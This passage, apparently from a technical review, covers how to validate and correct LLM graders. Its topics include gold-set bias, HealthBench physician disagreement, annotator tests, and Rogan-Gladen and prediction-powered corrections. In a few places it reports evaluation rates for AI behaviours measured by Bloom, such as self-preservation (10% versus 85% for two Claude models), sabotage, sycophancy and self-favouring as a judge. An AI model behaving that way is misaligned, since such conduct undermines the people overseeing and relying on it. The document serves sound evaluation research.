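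None of these calculations accounts for who did the labelling. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one grader with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The grader's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so random noise does not explain the gap. For Bloom, the people who developed the grader prompt also supplied the only set of human scores. Outsiders might draw some lines differently, for example between normal caution and self-preservation, and there is no figure for how closely two people would agree.

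### Why clear cases flatter a grader

People who write a small gold set often choose clear cases, because these are quick to label and nobody disputes the answers. Suppose a grader is right on 98% of clear cases and 70% of borderline ones. On a gold set of clear cases it looks 98% accurate. If 40% of the items in real use are borderline, its accuracy there is

0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 70% = 86.8%.

The grader's error rate is about 13%, more than six times the 2% estimated from the gold set. Another grader might be right on 98% of clear cases and 95% of borderline ones, for an accuracy of about 97% in real use. Both graders would score about the same on the clear cases, and adding more of those cases would only make the misleading figure more precise.

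A random sample of 40 real items would fix the bias but leave a lot of uncertainty. The first grader would get about 35 right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 95% for its accuracy.

BLiMP is a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. About 5.5% of the pairs are wrongly labelled, according to a majority of human judges. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found that model graders checking the labels agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs but caught only 9% to 20% of the wrongly labelled ones. As with the feedback on students' programs, so few items were bad that missing most of them barely lowered agreement. A single person caught 47% of the bad pairs but agreed with the majority on only 87% of all pairs, because most of the pairs that person flagged were fine.

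In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a grader that checked whether responses gave a faithful description agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105. It passed all 105, including the three that the researchers considered inaccurate. Three bad items are too few to show that the grader never catches one, because a grader that catches up to 63% of bad items could plausibly miss three in a row, by the same calculation as in the table above. The researchers also collected a separate challenge sample of 45 responses.

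One remedy is to deliberately include difficult items. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used an automatic verifier to look up references that models had written, and a grader to review many of the verifier's decisions. In an initial check, the combined system was right 96% of the time, but a grader that called every reference real could have scored the same. The researchers therefore labelled another 150 references, sampling more heavily from the groups most likely to be fabricated. They labelled these without seeing the system's evidence.

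When the grader overruled the verifier and called a reference real, it was right in 43 of 45 cases (96%). When it called a reference fabricated, it was right in 48 of 60. The weakest result was for references that the verifier had accepted and the grader had never reviewed. Only 12 of those 20 were real. With so few items, the 95% interval for this figure runs from 39% to 78%, but even its upper end is far below 96%.

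Adding difficult items to a sample changes its mix from that of real use, so overall accuracy needs reweighting. Another approach is to choose a small sample that resembles the whole. Jagadeesan, Shah and Koyejo (2026) first have models label every item, then select a subset on which the grader agrees with those labels as much as it does on the full set. People label only that subset. This method beat random selection in about 84% of comparisons, but it depends on how well the model labels approximate human ones.

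One drawback of borderline cases is that a single gold label may be arbitrary. Guerdan and colleagues studied 11 rating tasks and found that comparisons between graders and people can be heavily biased when everyone has to choose one rating but several are reasonable. Some of the errors on borderline items may therefore be legitimate differences of interpretation. Collecting several human ratings for each item shows how much people disagree, while leaving the items out hides it.

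Bloom's 40 transcripts were not all clear cases, since the team chose them from across the range of scores. But a wide range also raises a correlation. Suppose human scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and the grader's scores differ from them by random errors with a standard deviation of 1.8. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is then

3 / √(3² + 1.8²) = 0.86.

If the human scores varied half as much, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the same grader with the same errors would have a correlation of only 0.64. Real sets of transcripts can be much less varied than the 40 hand-labelled ones. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had an elicitation rate of 0% for sycophancy and sabotage, so nearly all of its transcripts on those behaviours scored below 7.

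### Faults that a small set catches

A few clear cases are still worth having, because some faults make a grader fail on almost everything. If a prompt reverses the scale, good items get low scores and bad ones get high scores. Results will also be obviously wrong or missing if a program cuts off the end of each transcript or can't find the score in the grader's reply, or if the grader misreads the rubric and scores, say, politeness instead of sabotage. A grader with a fault that affects half of all clear cases has only about a one in a thousand chance of grading all ten correctly in a set of ten.

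Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, ran such a test before an experiment with five graders and three datasets. They wrote five clearly good and five clearly bad items for each dataset. To pass, a grader had to return machine-readable scores, never rank a bad item above its paired good item, and tie on at most one pair. They added the allowance for a tie after Claude Haiku 4.5 produced one. GPT-6 Luna passed only after they raised its reasoning setting. They replaced Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite because its replies had the wrong format, and later traced the problem to the provider's batch system, which had not enforced the format.

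All five graders in the final panel had passed the test, but on real news summaries their combined scores had a Kendall rank correlation of only about 0.5 with expert ratings. Kendall's measure usually gives lower values than Spearman's. The test had shown that the graders worked, which is a much lower standard than agreeing with experts.

In *SGHA*, Gharat and Komiyama (2026) say they used clear cases only as a quality check. Their system reads published papers and proposes research problems, which five graders from different providers score from 0 to 10 on ten criteria. Before scoring the real proposals, each grader scored calibration examples that included vague topics, overly broad ideas and some stronger, well-sourced problem statements. Gharat and Komiyama wanted to see whether the graders applied the rubric in the intended direction, and did not use the results to tune separate prompts.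 They don't report the number of examples or a pass mark.

In the main comparison, SGHA's 15 proposals had an average overall score of 5.99, compared with 2.00 for proposals from a rival system, MOOSE-Star, and 5.84 for those from another, AI-Scientist-v2 running on Claude Opus. Graders that can tell a vague topic from a well-defined problem are probably right that SGHA's proposals were better formulated than MOOSE-Star's. The calibration examples don't similarly support the 0.15 difference between SGHA and AI-Scientist-v2.

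A test on clear cases can also miss a fault that affects every item. If a grader scores everything one point too low, a 2 becomes a 1 and a 9 becomes an 8, and both stay on the correct side of Bloom's threshold of 7. Spearman correlation misses the fault too, because the order doesn't change. But if people would give 30 of 100 transcripts a 7 or more, and 12 of those get exactly 7, the grader reports an elicitation rate of 18% instead of 30%. *KG2Cypher* (2026), a paper on a system that turns questions into database queries, simulated the same fault on 200 items. Every score was within one point of the correct one, so a measure that allows a one-point difference showed perfect agreement, but the average size of the errors revealed the problem.

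Gupta and colleagues argue that agreement at the extremes matters most for Bloom, because they often use the scores only to decide whether a behaviour is present. A grader that gives a 2 where a person would give a 3, or a 9 where a person would give a 10, does not change the elicitation rate. This is a good defence when few transcripts score near the threshold. In one set of conversations with an altered model, 60% scored from 1 to 3 and 24% from 7 to 9, which leaves about 16% in between. If people had scored a quarter of those middle transcripts at 7 or more, the rate would have risen only from 24% to 28%.

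Mistakes of that size would not affect Bloom's largest differences, such as the self-preservation rates of 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 85% for Claude Opus 4.1. They matter more when Bloom measures how often a model favours itself as a judge, where the rate was 43% for Opus 4.5 and 53% to 61% for most GPT models. Transcripts that score 6 or 7 could account for much of a ten-point gap, and a set of 40 transcripts with scores spread evenly from 1 to 10 would contain only about eight of them.

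## HealthBench and the disagreement among its physicians

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. Its human labels come from physicians and far outnumber Bloom's 40 transcripts. Arora and colleagues created the benchmark with 262 physicians from 60 countries. It contains 5,000 conversations about health and more than 48,000 criteria for grading the replies, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running it with open-source software. Many replies have grades from more than one physician, so the labels also show how often experts disagree.

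### Points for each criterion

Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the reply. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) quote two criteria in *Does the Citation Matter?*, which used the benchmark to test the AI summaries in Google's search results. One gives a reply 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and the other deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. The grader decides separately whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total.

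In an example from Inspect Evals, a woman with diabetes is afraid of needles and asks about starting insulin. Four criteria are worth 5, 7, 6 and 4 points, and two faults carry penalties of 8 and 2. A reply that meets all four criteria and avoids both faults scores 22 out of 22. If the grader overlooks the passage about needles, the score drops to 16 out of 22, or 73%. If it instead wrongly decides that the reply made up clinical information, the score drops to 14 out of 22, or 64%.

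### How closely the grader matched physicians

OpenAI's grader was GPT-4.1. Arora and colleagues checked it using 34 "consensus criteria", which apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the resulting data, in which 186 of the physicians gave 60,896 grades of "met" or "not met" to 29,511 cases. Each case is made up of a conversation, a reply and one criterion, and about 94% of the cases have grades from exactly two physicians.

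The measure of agreement is macro F1. With "met" in the place of "good" in the two-by-two table, and each physician's grade as a separate label, the formulas are

F1 for "met" = 2a / (2a + b + c)

F1 for "not met" = 2d / (2d + b + c)

and macro F1 is the average of the two. It gives the rarer label as much weight as the common one. In HealthBench, 77% of the physicians' grades are "met", so a grader that always answered "met" would have an F1 of 0.87 for that label but 0 for "not met", and a macro F1 of 0.44.

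GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 cases, it scored 0.707, while the physicians scored 0.681 against one another. HealthBench also reported that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between the grader and physicians. These percentages are probably macro F1 scores, since the physicians agreed unanimously on 77.5% of cases and their macro F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across the benchmark's themes.

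The check covers only the consensus criteria. Of the 41,180 criteria that Agnoli and colleagues applied to Google's summaries, 85% were each written for a single conversation. GPT-4.1's accuracy on those could be higher or lower than on the consensus criteria.

The result also doesn't apply to other graders. Inspect Evals uses the smaller GPT-4o mini by default. With that grader, three models failed 19% to 22% of the consensus criteria, compared with 8% to 12% in OpenAI's paper. The change of grader is a likely cause of the difference, though the newer runs used only 250 conversations and one of the models was a later version.

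### Where the disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out why physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They coded each grade as 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", then fitted a statistical model that divides the variation in grades among three sources:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Physician (some are stricter than others) | 2.4% |
| Criterion (some are harder to meet than others) | 15.8% |
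| Everything else, at the level of the case | 81.8% |

Strict and lenient physicians account for little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points.

The 81.8% is a share of the variation in grades, not the share of disagreement that comes from individual cases. The model has no separate term for the case, so if two physicians agree that one reply meets a criterion and another doesn't, that difference counts towards the 81.8% too.

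The published figures allow a rough correction. Two grades of the same case differ about 22% of the time, which corresponds to a variance of 0.11, or about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for strictness leaves about 59 points for disagreement over particular cases. The other 23 points or so of the 81.8 reflect differences between replies that physicians agree on.

Borgohain and Mariathas also found that the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the disagreement, depending on the method. Rewriting the most contentious criteria would therefore probably not help much. Medical specialty hardly mattered either. A model that used features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion could tell a split case from a unanimous one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

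Physicians had separately tagged some conversations by type of uncertainty. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out context or was ambiguously worded. They disagreed on 13.4% where the only uncertainty was in the medical evidence, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty. Evaluators can add missing context to a conversation, but these tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

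Some of the remaining disagreement may be due to chance. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, 53% of the time.

### Disagreement over middling replies

Physicians disagreed most about replies of middling quality. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of grades that were "met". Disagreement was 38.5% when less than half of the grades were "met" and 1.9% when more than 94% were, and their fitted curve shows disagreement rising and then falling as quality improves. The lower group includes both middling and very bad replies, so the evidence that physicians agree about very bad ones comes mainly from the curve.

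Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. If each physician independently has a probability p of answering "met", two of them disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 0.5 but 9.5% when p is 0.95. With two physicians, a case where half the grades are "met" is a disagreement by definition. To reduce this problem, Borgohain and Mariathas left out the case in question when they measured quality. Quality then explained 3.0% of the variation, down from 8.3% but still much more than chance would produce.

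A gold set that leaves out the cases experts disagree on would therefore lose many of the middling replies. Like any set of clear cases, it would make the grader look more reliable than it is.

### What "as good as a physician" means

Suppose every case has a right answer and each physician independently gets 13% of cases wrong. Two physicians then agree on

0.87² + 0.13² = 77%

of cases, about the same as in HealthBench. A grader that agrees with physicians 77% of the time would also be wrong on 13% of cases, if its errors were independent of theirs. A perfect grader would agree with them only 87% of the time. Matching the physicians' agreement with one another therefore means matching their error rate. If physicians share a mistaken belief, a grader that shares it will score higher than one that knows better.

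Physician disagreement limits how high a grader can score, because when two physicians split, any verdict contradicts one of them. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 mostly reflects this limit, but the limit is well above 0.709. If every case had two grades, a grader that was right on all the unanimous cases would score between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on how it handled the splits. GPT-4.1 must therefore also have contradicted physicians on many cases where they agreed with each other.

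Some medical studies use a majority vote as the reference instead of single physicians. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared a grader with the majority vote of three physicians on 1,296 judgements and reported a macro F1 of 0.930. For a human baseline, the researchers compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth settled any disagreement between those two. The physicians averaged 0.904. As in the held-out comparison by He and colleagues, this makes the grader's and the physicians' scores roughly comparable.

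The standard physicians set for a grader also depends on the task and on which physicians are chosen. HealthBench's figures imply a kappa of about 0.36 between two physicians. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of HealthBench's conversations for Japan. Its physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 shared judgements, slightly less often than HealthBench's physicians, but their kappa was higher, at 0.51. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), pairs of physicians from a panel of ten averaged 84.1% agreement and a kappa of 0.61. The grader in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, had a macro F1 of 0.844 against one group of physicians and 0.808 against another on the same 82,500 decisions.

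### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal way to decide whether a grader can replace human annotators, the people who label the items. It doesn't require gold labels. The steps are:

1. At least three people label a random sample of items, and the grader labels the same items.
2. The evaluator sets one person aside. For each item, the evaluator works out what share of the remaining people chose the same label as the grader, and what share chose the same label as the person set aside.
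3. The evaluator counts how often the grader's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the grader's. Ties count for both.
4. A paired t-test checks whether the grader's rate is higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the lower cost of using a model.
5. The evaluator repeats steps 2 to 4 for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it beats at least half of the people.

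Suppose three physicians grade a reply "met", "met" and "not met", and the grader says "met". If we set aside the third physician, the grader matches both of the others and the third physician matches neither, so the grader wins the item. If we set aside the first physician instead, the grader and that physician each match one of the remaining two, so they tie.

Now suppose that over 100 items the grader does better than a particular physician on 10, does worse on 15 and ties on 75. The grader's rate is 85% and the physician's is 90%. The average difference is 0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the test statistic is

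t = (0.05 − ε) / (0.5 / √100).

With ε at 0.2, t is −3, which is clearly significant, so the grader beats this physician. With ε at 0.1, t is −1, which is not significant, so it does not. In both cases the physician matched colleagues slightly more often than the grader did.

Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The test needs at least 30 items; 50 to 100 are usually enough when ε is 0.2, and 100 to 150 when it is 0.1. In their experiments, nearly every grader passed when ε was above 0.3 and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05, so the choice of ε can decide the result. The recommended allowance is largest for experts because their time is expensive. That makes sense for routine labelling, but an evaluator may want a much smaller allowance where a wrong grade could hide dangerous medical advice.

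Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With some form of prompting, at least one model passed on nine of them. None passed on MT-Bench, although GPT-4 had agreed with people there more often than people agreed with one another. The sample was small, with about 82 items per person and only two people on most items, so the failures may partly reflect a lack of data.

A pass can also be misleading. People gave summaries the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. The small model Mistral-v3 passed because it also gave mostly top scores, even though its scores across all four aspects of the summaries had a correlation of only 0.12 with human scores. Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting the items when labels are this lopsided.

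HealthBench doesn't meet the test's requirements, because most cases have only two physicians and different physicians graded different cases. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows different people to label different items. The method repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the grader's label. The grader passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. About 100 items are often enough. However, only about 1,700 of HealthBench's cases have the three labels the method needs, and those cases may not be typical.

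Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of the combinations with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 datasets, but no model passed on a set of persuasion ratings. In simulations, a grader that answered at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1 on a chance-corrected scale, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

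### When more than one label is right

All these comparisons assume that each person's label shows what that person thinks. Often a person sees a case for both labels but has to pick one. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy. They recommend asking raters for a "response set", meaning every label they consider reasonable.

Take an invented criterion, "tells the user to seek emergency care", and a reply that says to call an ambulance if the pain spreads to the arm. The advice is conditional, so it is unclear whether the reply meets the criterion. Ten physicians and two graders judge it:

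| | Only "met" is reasonable | Only "not met" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Choice when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 "met", 8 "not met" |
| Grader A | | | yes | "met" |
| Grader B | | yes | | "not met" |

The six undecided physicians all choose "not met" to be cautious, so that becomes the gold label. Only Grader B matches it. If the gold set has four other items and both graders get them right, B scores 100% and A scores 80%.

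The response sets reverse the order. Eight of the ten physicians would accept "met" and eight would accept "not met", so the human result is (0.8, 0.8). Grader A's is (1, 1) and Grader B's is (0, 1). The squared distances from the human result are

A: (1 − 0.8)² + (1 − 0.8)² = 0.08

B: (0 − 0.8)² + (1 − 0.8)² = 0.68.

Grader A is much closer to what the physicians think. An evaluator who wants to give credit whenever most physicians would accept "met" should choose A, but B scores better against the forced labels.

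Guerdan and colleagues tested nine models and found that forced choices could lead evaluators to select a grader that performed up to 31% worse than the one the researchers' method selected. In an earlier version with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on a toxicity task under forced choice, but Mistral Small, which ranked seventh, best reproduced human decisions about which texts to allow.

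These results depend partly on assumptions, because Guerdan and colleagues had no human response sets. They started from existing forced choices and varied how often a person who chose one label would also have accepted the other, using a range taken from the graders' own behaviour. The 31% is therefore the worst result in a simulation, and the usual loss may be much smaller. When they assumed that people would rarely have accepted both labels, a measure comparing the full spread of human and model labels did nearly as well as response sets.

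HealthBench's physicians could answer only "met" or "not met". A split between two of them might mean that they firmly disagreed, or that both saw the case as borderline and resolved it differently. Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions on when to use it. For an existing dataset, evaluators can collect both forced choices and response sets on a small sample to estimate how people resolve borderline cases. In the simulations, doing this for 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item.

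## Correcting a model-graded score with human labels

An evaluator who knows how often a grader is wrong can correct its scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method from epidemiology, where researchers use imperfect tests to estimate how common a disease is. The method treats the gold labels as true, so any errors in them carry over into the corrected score.

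### Why a raw pass rate is biased

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It passes 90% of good answers and, by mistake, 30% of bad ones. If θ is the true share of good answers, the expected pass rate is

p = 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ.

If a grader passes 30% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, the raw score is correct on average only when the model's true rate of right answers is 75%. Below that rate, the grader passes more wrong answers than it fails right ones, so the score is too high, and above it the score is too low. A model with a true rate of 50% scores 60% on average, and one with a true rate of 90% scores 84%, so a real gap of 40 points shrinks to 24.

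Grading more answers doesn't remove the bias, because it only gives a more precise estimate of p, which is the wrong quantity. Lee and colleagues warn that some reported improvements in models may come from this kind of bias.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

With q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity, the general formula is p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ). Solving it for θ gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

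θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

For a raw score of 72%, the corrected score is (0.72 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 70%. Subtracting 0.3 removes the 30 points that a model would get with no good answers, and dividing by 0.6 undoes the shrinking of differences between scores.

The denominator is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. If J is 0, no formula can correct the scores. Some real graders are close to 0. The grader of programming feedback in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, so its J is 0.21. Dividing by 0.21 makes any error in the raw score almost five times as large.

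The correction also depends on where the gold set comes from. The grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 might score 0.98 on both measures if the gold set contained only clear cases. If a model's true rate is 30%, its raw score is 48%, and a correction based on the clear cases would leave it at 48%.

### How uncertain the corrected score is

Sampling error enters through the graded answers, the good gold items and the bad gold items. For n graded answers, m₁ good gold items and m₀ bad ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

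[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

With 1,000 graded answers, a raw score of 72%, and 50 good and 50 bad gold items, this is

(0.00020 + 0.00038 + 0.00088) / 0.36 = 0.0041.

The standard error is the square root, 0.064, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 12.5 points either way. Most of the variance comes from the gold set, so more labels help much more than more graded answers:

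| Human labels | Graded answers | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 good and 50 bad gold items | 1,000 | ±12.5 points |
| 50 good and 50 bad gold items | unlimited | ±11.6 points |
| 500 good and 500 bad gold items | 1,000 | ±5.9 points |
| 100 answers from the model under test | none | ±9.0 points |
| 1,000 answers from the model under test | none | ±2.8 points |

For small gold sets, Lee and colleagues recommend an adjusted formula that adds one success and one failure to the counts used to estimate each error rate. In the first row, this formula gives an interval from 58% to 85%.

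### When a grader saves labels

The last two rows of the table don't use the grader. People label a random sample of the model's answers, and the score is the share they pass. With the same number of human labels, this score is more precise than a corrected grader score. The comparison also slightly favors the grader, because people can't tell which answers are bad before reading them. If 30% of answers are bad, they would have to label about 167 to find 50 bad ones.

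A better grader can reverse the result. Lee and colleagues work out the condition for a grader whose sensitivity and specificity both equal q, with unlimited graded answers and a large gold set. The corrected score has the smaller variance when

q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)² < θ(1 − θ).

A grader needs a q of at least about 0.854 to meet this condition. With a q of 0.9, the grader helps if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 70%, correcting that grader's score with 100 gold labels would give as precise an estimate as about 149 gold labels used without the grader.

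In their poster for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Lee and colleagues use Chatbot Arena data to compare several current graders with this standard. None of the graders is accurate enough to meet it yet, although the stronger ones come closer.

The method can still save work if a team uses one gold set for many models. For 20 models with true rates near 70%, the team would need 2,000 direct labels to get a margin of 9 points for each model. A gold set of 500 good and 500 bad items would give a margin of about 6 points for each, if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on every model's answers.

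### Tests of the method

Lee and colleagues first tested the correction in simulations with the same error rates of 0.9 and 0.7. They tried 21 true rates from 0% to 100%, each with 1,000 graded answers and 200 gold items, and repeated every simulation 10,000 times. The usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except where the bias was small. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

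They then estimated how often each of six older models, including GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B, won in Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1-mini judged the pairs, and people's votes on a random 10% of them served as the gold set. Over 100 random splits, the correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but their margins of 9 to 13 points were too wide to separate models of similar quality.

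A team can sometimes narrow the interval by choosing how many good and bad items to label. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each to get rough error rates, then aiming for

m₀ ≈ m₁ × (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)].

With a raw score of 72% and 100 labels, the formula gives 60 good items and 40 bad ones, which lowers the margin only from 12.5 to 12.3 points. The reduction is larger when good answers are rare. With a raw score of 36% and a true rate of 10%, the formula gives about 25 good items and 75 bad ones, and the margin falls from 19.7 to 16.4 points. The formula is an approximation for accurate graders, and in this case an even larger share of bad items would lower the margin slightly more. Choosing the mix is easiest when people have already labelled the answers. Choosing items by the grader's verdict instead would distort the error rates, because including extra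 answers that the grader failed makes its sensitivity look too low.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an alternative method that doesn't need the grader's sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the answers, and the evaluator measures the difference between the grader's pass rate on that sample and theirs. Suppose people pass 70 of 100 answers and the grader passes 72 of the same 100. The grader's pass rate is 2 points too high, so the evaluator subtracts 2 points from its 72% on the other 1,000 answers and gets 70%.

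A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight to give the grader:

θ = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (grader's pass rate on the other answers − its pass rate on the sample).

The formula uses only the human labels when λ is 0 and is ordinary PPI when λ is 1. The best λ depends on how closely the grader's verdicts follow the labels, and is about 0.57 in this example. If the grader is useless, the best λ falls towards 0 and the estimate relies on the human labels alone, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction divides by a number close to 0.

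In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that for pass-or-fail verdicts, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples unless the grader is perfect. PPI++ has the smallest variance possible from the same data. In their simulations, the advantage was largest for weak graders. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

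They also tested the methods on recent Chatbot Arena votes, in which people compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Qwen3-235B. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders and kept human votes on only 10% of each set, or 41 to 49 votes. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen, whose intervals covered most of the possible range.

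However, a simple 90% interval computed from 41 to 49 human votes alone is only about 23 to 26 points wide. PPI++ avoided the damage that a poor correction can do, but the graders don't seem to have added any precision. On the Qwen3 pairs, both graders had a J of just 0.14.

### When the gold set differs from the test set

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) assumes that the grader's average error is the same in the gold set as in the new data. That average depends on the mix of good and bad answers, because the grader makes different errors on each. The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't require the mix to match, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

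Suppose 75% of the answers in a gold set are good, but a new model gets 50% right. The grader that passes 90% of good answers and fails 70% of bad ones scores the new model at 60%. Its average error on the gold set is zero, so PPI subtracts nothing and the estimate stays at 60%. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct value, (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 50%.

The table compares the methods. Its margins are for the earlier case, with a true rate of 70%, 1,000 graded answers and 100 gold items drawn at random from the same source. The last column shows the expected estimate for the new model, whose true rate is 50%.

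| Method | 95% margin without a shift | What must stay the same | Estimate after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels in the gold set alone | ±9.0 points | True pass rate | 75% |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±12.5 points | Sensitivity and specificity | 50% |
| PPI | ±8.3 points | The grader's average error | 60% |
| PPI++ | ±7.3 points | Human and grader pass rates | 67% |
| Average label for each verdict | ±7.3 points | Share of passes, and of fails, that are good answers | 66% |

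Lee and colleagues found the same pattern. When they fixed the true rate at 50% and varied the gold set's rate from 25% to 75%, only the Rogan-Gladen estimator stayed unbiased.

The method in the last row uses the gold set to find the share of good answers among those the grader passed (90%) and among those it failed (30%). The grader passes 60% of the new model's answers and fails 40%, so the estimate is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%. The 90% and 30% are wrong for the new model, because a pass is weaker evidence of a good answer when good answers are rarer.

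Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use a version of this method for graders that give numerical scores. They fit a curve that predicts the average gold label from the grader's score and never falls as the score rises. The curve can also account for the answer's length. For pass-or-fail grades, this approach gives narrower intervals than Rogan-Gladen, but it becomes biased when the share of good answers changes.

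Their safeguard is an audit in which the evaluator labels a small sample for each new system and checks whether the curve's predictions are right on average. If they aren't, the evaluator fits a new curve or declines to report a score.

Landesberg and Narayan tested this on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five systems, one of them instructed to be unhelpful. With gold labels for 5% of the answers, the method ranked 99% of system pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Intervals around the raw scores missed the true value in all 50 runs, while the corrected ones contained it about 95% of the time. The audit passed three systems and flagged the unhelpful one, for which the curve's predictions were off by 0.31. The gold labels came from GPT-5, though, so the experiment shows that a cheap grader can stand in for an expensive one but doesn't test how well either agrees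 with people.

### Error rates from another model's answers

The Rogan-Gladen correction depends on the grader making mistakes at the same rates on every model's answers. In an invented example, two models both have a true rate of 70%. The grader's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.7 for the first model and 0.5 for the second, perhaps because the second model's mistakes are harder to spot. The raw scores are 72% and 78%. If the evaluator corrects both scores using the grader's error rates on the first model, the results are 70% and 80%, which widens the false gap from 6 points to 10.

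Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology and mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge. On biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. Gemma 4 had a J of 0.53 for Qwen's answers and 0.18 for Gemma 3's.

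The table shows the estimated accuracy of Gemma 3 minus that of Qwen 2.5, in percentage points. "Shared" means that one set of error rates was used for both models, and "separate" means that each model had its own set.

| Method | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 | Mathematics, Mistral Large | Mathematics, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
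| Rogan-Gladen, shared | −33.0 | −21.8 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate | −0.2 | −6.6 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| PPI++, separate | +14.9 | +13.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

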